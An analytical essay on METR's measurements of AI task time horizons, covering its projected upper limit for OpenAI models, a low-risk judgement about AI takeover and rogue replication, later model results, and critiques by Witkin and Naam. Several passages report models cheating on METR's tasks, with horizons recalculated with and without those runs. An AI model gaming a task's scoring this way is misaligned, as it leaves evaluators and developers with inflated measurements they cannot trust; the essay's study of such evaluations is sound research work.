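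In its November 2025 projection, METR accounted for the delay by assuming that OpenAI might have had a model as good as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 60 days before that model's release.

### The six-month projection

METR wanted an upper limit for the horizon of any model OpenAI might build in the following six months, provided that the trend held. It calculated the limit in these steps:

1. Resample the task families, tasks and runs, as for a confidence interval. From each resample, estimate both the growth rate of OpenAI's horizons over the past years and the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
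2. Move that horizon 60 days into the past, to allow for unreleased models, and extend it forward at the growth rate from the same resample.
3. For each future date, take the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons, the value that only 2.5% of the resamples exceed.

Extending the trend to April 2026 gave 13 hours and 25 minutes. METR estimated that most other ways of extending it would give less than 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its limit.

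The projection makes pessimistic assumptions about both the current time horizon and its growth. Starting from the central estimate of 162 minutes, the horizon would have to double every 96 days to reach 13 hours and 25 minutes by the end of April, counting the extra 60 days. Starting from 350 minutes, the top of the model's interval, it would have to double only every 185 days (author's arithmetic). Without the extra 60 days or any other allowance, doubling the central estimate every 7 months leads to about four hours and 40 minutes, and doubling it every 4 months leads to about six hours and 50 minutes, roughly half of METR's projection.

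METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had shared anything about its schedule. OpenAI later shared confidential information that METR says made it more confident that 20 hours was a justified limit, but readers can't check that information.

The resampling accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and runs, but not for a possible change in the trend itself. METR said that an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend. It also noted that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months.

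#### From 20 hours to low risk

An agent with a 50% horizon below 20 hours would fail more often than it succeeded at software projects longer than that. If its 80% horizon were a quarter as long, it would fail more than a fifth of the time at day-long tasks, such as building an expert program for an unfamiliar board game. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors in messier work, such as stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party.

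METR applied this to research automation and rogue replication. Agents that fail this often need their code checked, and if checking and correcting it takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, research can't speed up tenfold unless people largely stop checking. A rogue model would have to work reliably while the police and fraud investigators tried to stop it, and METR thought this would be much harder than the tasks in its tests. METR concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from on-trend OpenAI agents in the next six months was very low.

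The argument does not need a precise limit, since it would work equally well with 10 hours or 20. Its weaker step is the judgement that 20 hours is still too short to be dangerous. METR had no measurements connecting horizons of that length to either danger, and relied on experience with much weaker models. The conclusion also applies only to OpenAI, and only if the trend holds.

#### OpenAI's later models

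METR's later estimates for OpenAI's models stayed below the projection. The estimates were about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 and about 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.4's estimate was 5.7 hours under the standard rule for cheating, according to Smith, and 13 hours if cheating counts as success, which is just below the limit.

The April limit is too high to compare with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December. METR's upper limit started at roughly 350 minutes, the top of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's interval, 60 days before that model's release. If the limit grew steadily to 13 hours and 25 minutes in April, it was about eight hours in mid-December (author's arithmetic). GPT-5.2 was below that too, but not by much. The change of tasks also made the limit easier to exceed. METR made the projection on TH1 but measured the later models on TH1.1, which had lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%. GPT-5.2 might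 well have had a shorter horizon on the old tasks.

GPT-5.5 was public by early May but has no estimate, so the comparison leaves out what was probably OpenAI's best public model of the period. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, after the six months ended, but by METR's 60-day assumption OpenAI could have had a model this good in April. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours under the standard rule, which is below the projection. If METR drops the runs in which the model cheated, the horizon is 71 hours, five times the projection. METR doesn't consider either figure robust, so the most relevant test has no clear result.

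The time horizons of the models METR could measure well stayed below the projected upper limit. This supports METR's use of the projection as an upper limit, but it is weak evidence for the trend, because a limit this high would also have held if progress had slowed or stopped.

#### Anthropic's models

Anthropic's models came closer to the limit, and one central estimate exceeded it. In February, METR first published an estimate of 14 and a half hours for Claude Opus 4.6, already more than it had projected for OpenAI in April. The correction in March reduced this to just under 12 hours, which is below the April projection but above the roughly ten hours that steady growth of the limit would have allowed in early February (author's arithmetic). Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

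These results show that one developer's trend guarantees little about the most capable models from other developers. A government or company that had read METR's November finding as a general forecast would have needed to revisit it within three or four months. The results don't refute METR's projection, which used only OpenAI's growth rate. They also don't show that either model was above the limit, since the models' intervals start at about five and eight and a half hours.

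In its investigation of Anthropic, METR also found what looks like the kind of break it had excluded. From the available evidence, it estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR very tentatively attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. This break differs somewhat from both of those METR had named in 2025. If AI is speeding up its own development, a growth rate estimated from past models will be too low for the next ones, and bootstrapping over tasks and runs won't detect the error.

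## Comparisons with work outside the task suite

A two-hour horizon on METR's chart refers to self-contained tasks that a program can score. Real work is usually less tidy, and a small drop in success can mean a large drop in the horizon. Suppose real work divides a model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a factor *k* at every task length. The horizon on real work is then

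$$h_{\text{real}} = \frac{h}{k^{1/\beta}}$$

On METR's original tasks, the average slope is about 0.6 per doubling of task length, which is a *β* of about 0.87 in this formula. Halving the odds of success turns a 50% chance into 33% and, with that slope, makes the horizon about 2.2 times shorter. If *k* is the same for every model, the horizon on real work doubles as fast as the measured one but lags behind it. With halved odds and horizons that double every four months, the lag is about four and a half months (author's arithmetic). If *k* rises as models improve, the horizon on real work also grows more slowly than the measured one.

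### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues looked for such a penalty within the original suite. They listed 16 properties that make work messy, such as irreversible mistakes or an environment that changes by itself, and counted how many applied to each task of a minute or longer. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

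Models did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. But their success rates rose about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the other half, so the penalty for messiness seems to have stayed roughly constant within the suite. This is little evidence about work as messy as writing a paper, because the suite includes no tasks that messy.

### Witkin's objections

Witkin draws a harsher conclusion from the same data. No model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and he argues that METR should have made this its main result because those tasks are the closest to real work. METR concedes that they are closer, but success rates also depend on task length. The models in the 2025 paper had horizons of an hour at most, so they would have failed most of the long tasks even if those tasks had not been messy. A separate horizon for the messier half would have been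 more informative than either figure.

Witkin also objects that models may have seen the answers in training. METR acknowledges that about 34% of the HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the first suite. He found that eleven of these have public solutions and another ten consist of public tasks without public solutions. When METR later recalculated the horizons using only private tasks, most models' horizons moved by no more than 5 to 10%, which suggests that memorisation is not a large problem for most of them. But METR counted only about 15% of the newer suite as public, far less than Witkin's share, so the two seem to use different definitions.

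Witkin also objects to how METR chose the people it timed. For HCAST, METR recruited 140 engineers, mainly through its employees' professional networks, and each attempted about four tasks. He calls it unscientific to generalise from about three people per task who all come from the same circle. METR defines a task's length as the time skilled people take, so its sample doesn't need to represent all programmers. But skilled people from METR's network may be faster or slower than those elsewhere, and its confidence intervals don't allow for that. If their times were off by the same factor on every task, the doubling time would not change.

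Finally, METR paid these engineers $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. Bonuses partly counteract this. Anyone who succeeded received a bonus of half their hourly rate for the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person received the full rate. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone paid $100 an hour would get $200 for succeeding and $400 for being fastest. An extra hour would bring in $100 but could cost $400 (author's arithmetic). Someone with no hope of being fastest would still gain by taking longer. If many did, METR's tasks take less time than it recorded and its horizon estimates are too long.

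Witkin's objections are good reasons to doubt the length of the horizons, but they do less to explain why the horizons keep growing.

### Code that passes the tests

METR tested the effect of automatic scoring directly in an August 2025 research update. It gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks took experienced developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed attempts by hand and found none that a maintainer could add to the project without changes. Typical problems were missing tests, poor formatting and code that was hard to read or maintain.

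The automatic result is close to the 43% chance of success that the curve predicts for a task of 1.3 hours, given a horizon of 56 minutes and the average slope of 0.87 (author's arithmetic). METR's horizon therefore carried over fairly well to real tasks when a program scored them. Under the stricter standard, there was no success rate from which to calculate a horizon.

The code was more useful than its score of zero suggests. METR estimated that the attempts that passed the tests needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time a developer would have spent on the whole task. A developer could still save time with such an agent if checking its work didn't take too long. But nobody could have left the agent to work alone, and METR relied on this kind of gap between passing tests and producing finished work when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low-risk. The study covers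 one model at one point in time, so it can't show whether the gap is growing.

### The developer trial

The 18 tasks came from a randomised trial that METR had published a month earlier. In that trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from about 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

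The trial measured people working with AI, while the time horizon is based on how often AI succeeds alone, so the two results don't contradict each other. The developers in the trial also knew their code very well, so they had less use for help than the newcomers whose times METR uses for its tasks. Still, the trial shows that a model with an hour-long horizon can make skilled people slower at real work. It is also a reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them.

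The result applies to the AI tools of early 2025. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions a longer replication then under way, and METR published an update on it on February 24, 2026. In the update, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

Neither result is statistically significant, and both probably understate the benefit of AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster.

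### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared nine existing benchmarks to test whether AI is unusually good at software. It fitted the same kind of curve to published scores. Where only an overall score was available, it assumed the average slope from METR's own tasks and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. Some of the human times were rough estimates, such as those for questions from a mathematics contest, which were based partly on the author's own experience of taking the exam.

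Models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, contest mathematics and competitive programming, with doubling times of two to six months. METR's own tasks were in the middle of this group. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR put these tasks about two years behind the others. A fifty-fold gap equals about two years of progress if horizons double every four months. Poor tools may explain part of the gap, because one benchmark's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

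Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. This was also the only one of these measurements that came from real use instead of a benchmark. It shows that a long doubling time is possible outside benchmarks, but one product is not enough to establish a rule, and driving differs from office work in many other ways.

A time horizon makes no sense for some work, because tasks that involve more material aren't much harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which isn't a useful measure of the model. Marcus's example of a model that can't follow a two-hour film was therefore a risky prediction, although answering set questions is easier than discussing a plot.

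METR warned that all benchmarks are probably easier for models than real tasks in the same field. Benchmark tasks take few resources to run and score, so it is easy to train models on similar tasks. METR did not know how large the gap was, or whether it was a constant factor or a difference in growth rate.

### Judgment and open-ended research

Lee points out that real tasks are also hard to score because people may disagree about whether the result is good. METR included some work of this kind in its November 2026 update. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

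Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. The results show that these models lack some abilities that AI research requires, even though recent models can finish week-long programming tasks. The results don't show how fast that weakness is shrinking, because if no model produces a useful evaluation, older and newer models get the same score even if the newer ones are much closer to succeeding.

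A result of zero is also more informative when compared with a human success rate, because researchers discard many of their own ideas. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

METR used the speedrun to test a new measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. METR considers this figure very uncertain. It gave six models up to $10,000 per run, and each run started from a version that volunteers had already improved many times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 made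 it about 1.5% faster.

The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of a person's work (author's arithmetic). This figure compares costs and, unlike a time horizon, does not measure how often a model succeeds. But it suggests that the best models could contribute the equivalent of more than a day or two of work to a real research project. However, the speedrun has a clear goal that can be measured by timing, and designing a useful evaluation does not. Models' abilities may therefore transfer more easily to real work when the models can check the result.

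### OpenAI's internal tasks

Data from inside AI companies come closest to measuring how long a real task a model can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) analysed the outcomes of tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. Success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths, but in the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

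OpenAI's November *Research acceleration* update estimated how often agents succeeded on their own. The table shows its figures and the horizons implied by a logistic curve through the two groups of tasks. The author calculated the last three rows, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
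| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope *β* | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

OpenAI's measure differs from METR's in several ways. The tasks are whatever researchers happened to need done, so they change from month to month. An AI system judges whether an agent succeeded, and OpenAI estimates human completion times rather than measuring them. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may make the agents look better if those tasks were also the hard ones. The company is also reporting on its own products, and outsiders can't check the data.

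Average success rates varied widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A horizon calculated from average success rates therefore depends on which tasks researchers delegate.

#### Naam's reading

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues from these data that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which published a similar chart for a single period. His adjustments for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools make the OpenAI figure higher than the company's own data would give. He estimates that METR's scale would give 80% horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

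The benchmark side of this comparison is Naam's estimate, not a METR measurement. He derived it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, using a rule of thumb that five more points double the 80% horizon. A horizon 33 times as long as 16 minutes is nearly nine hours, more than twice the four hours he gives for Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the gap could therefore come from extending that rule to stronger models.

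More of the gap could come from how each side measures human time. METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same repairs. Naam puts this difference at up to tenfold. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the code, a factor of 5 to 18 would reduce the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold (author's arithmetic). The rest would reflect messier tasks, stricter standards or errors in the estimates.

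Naam's choice of 80% also makes the gap sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete. If one task in ten is impossible, a model has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With October's slope, this shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of almost three, but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.4 (author's arithmetic). Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but the result depends heavily on how many impossible tasks he assumes.

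#### Whether real-work horizons grow more slowly

Naam also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. The horizons in the table support him on this point. The implied 80% horizon rose by less than a third in seven months, which would mean a doubling time of about 19 months. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, which means that it doubled in about five months, between METR's four-month and seven-month trends. (Both doubling times are the author's arithmetic.)

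The 50% figure is the better guide here because it is much closer to the task lengths. The 80% figure comes from extending a curve from tasks of two to eight hours down to 15 minutes, so any error in the slope changes it a lot. METR's own 80% estimates also barely moved between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, then more than doubled with Claude Opus 4.6. Four months of little growth at 80% are therefore weak evidence of a lasting difference.

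The choice of tasks could also bias OpenAI's growth rate in either direction. Researchers delegated more complex work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress if the newer tasks were harder than older ones of the same length. They also used agents more to monitor training runs, where success is common, which would make progress look faster.

It is unclear whether the gap between these horizons and METR's is widening. GPT-5.4's horizon, as Smith reports it, is 5.7 hours under the standard rule, about seven times OpenAI's implied 50% horizon for March. If cheating counts as success, it is 13 hours, or 15 times OpenAI's figure (author's arithmetic). A 40-hour work week for GPT-6 Astra would be 18 times the October figure, so the gap widened much less if the March comparison uses the 13-hour horizon. The Astra figure also comes from METR's new tasks, and METR's figures for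 both models are second-hand.

There is still good reason to expect the gap to widen. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so more of it should improve models faster at METR's kind of task than at work that requires judgment. But Kwa and colleagues found no clear slowdown in progress on messier tasks, and OpenAI's agents improved quickly on tasks of several hours. The evidence that horizons are shorter on real work is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they grow more slowly there. OpenAI could test whether they grow more slowly by saving a fixed set of its researchers' tasks, with the code as it was at the time, and running each new model on both that set and METR's suite.
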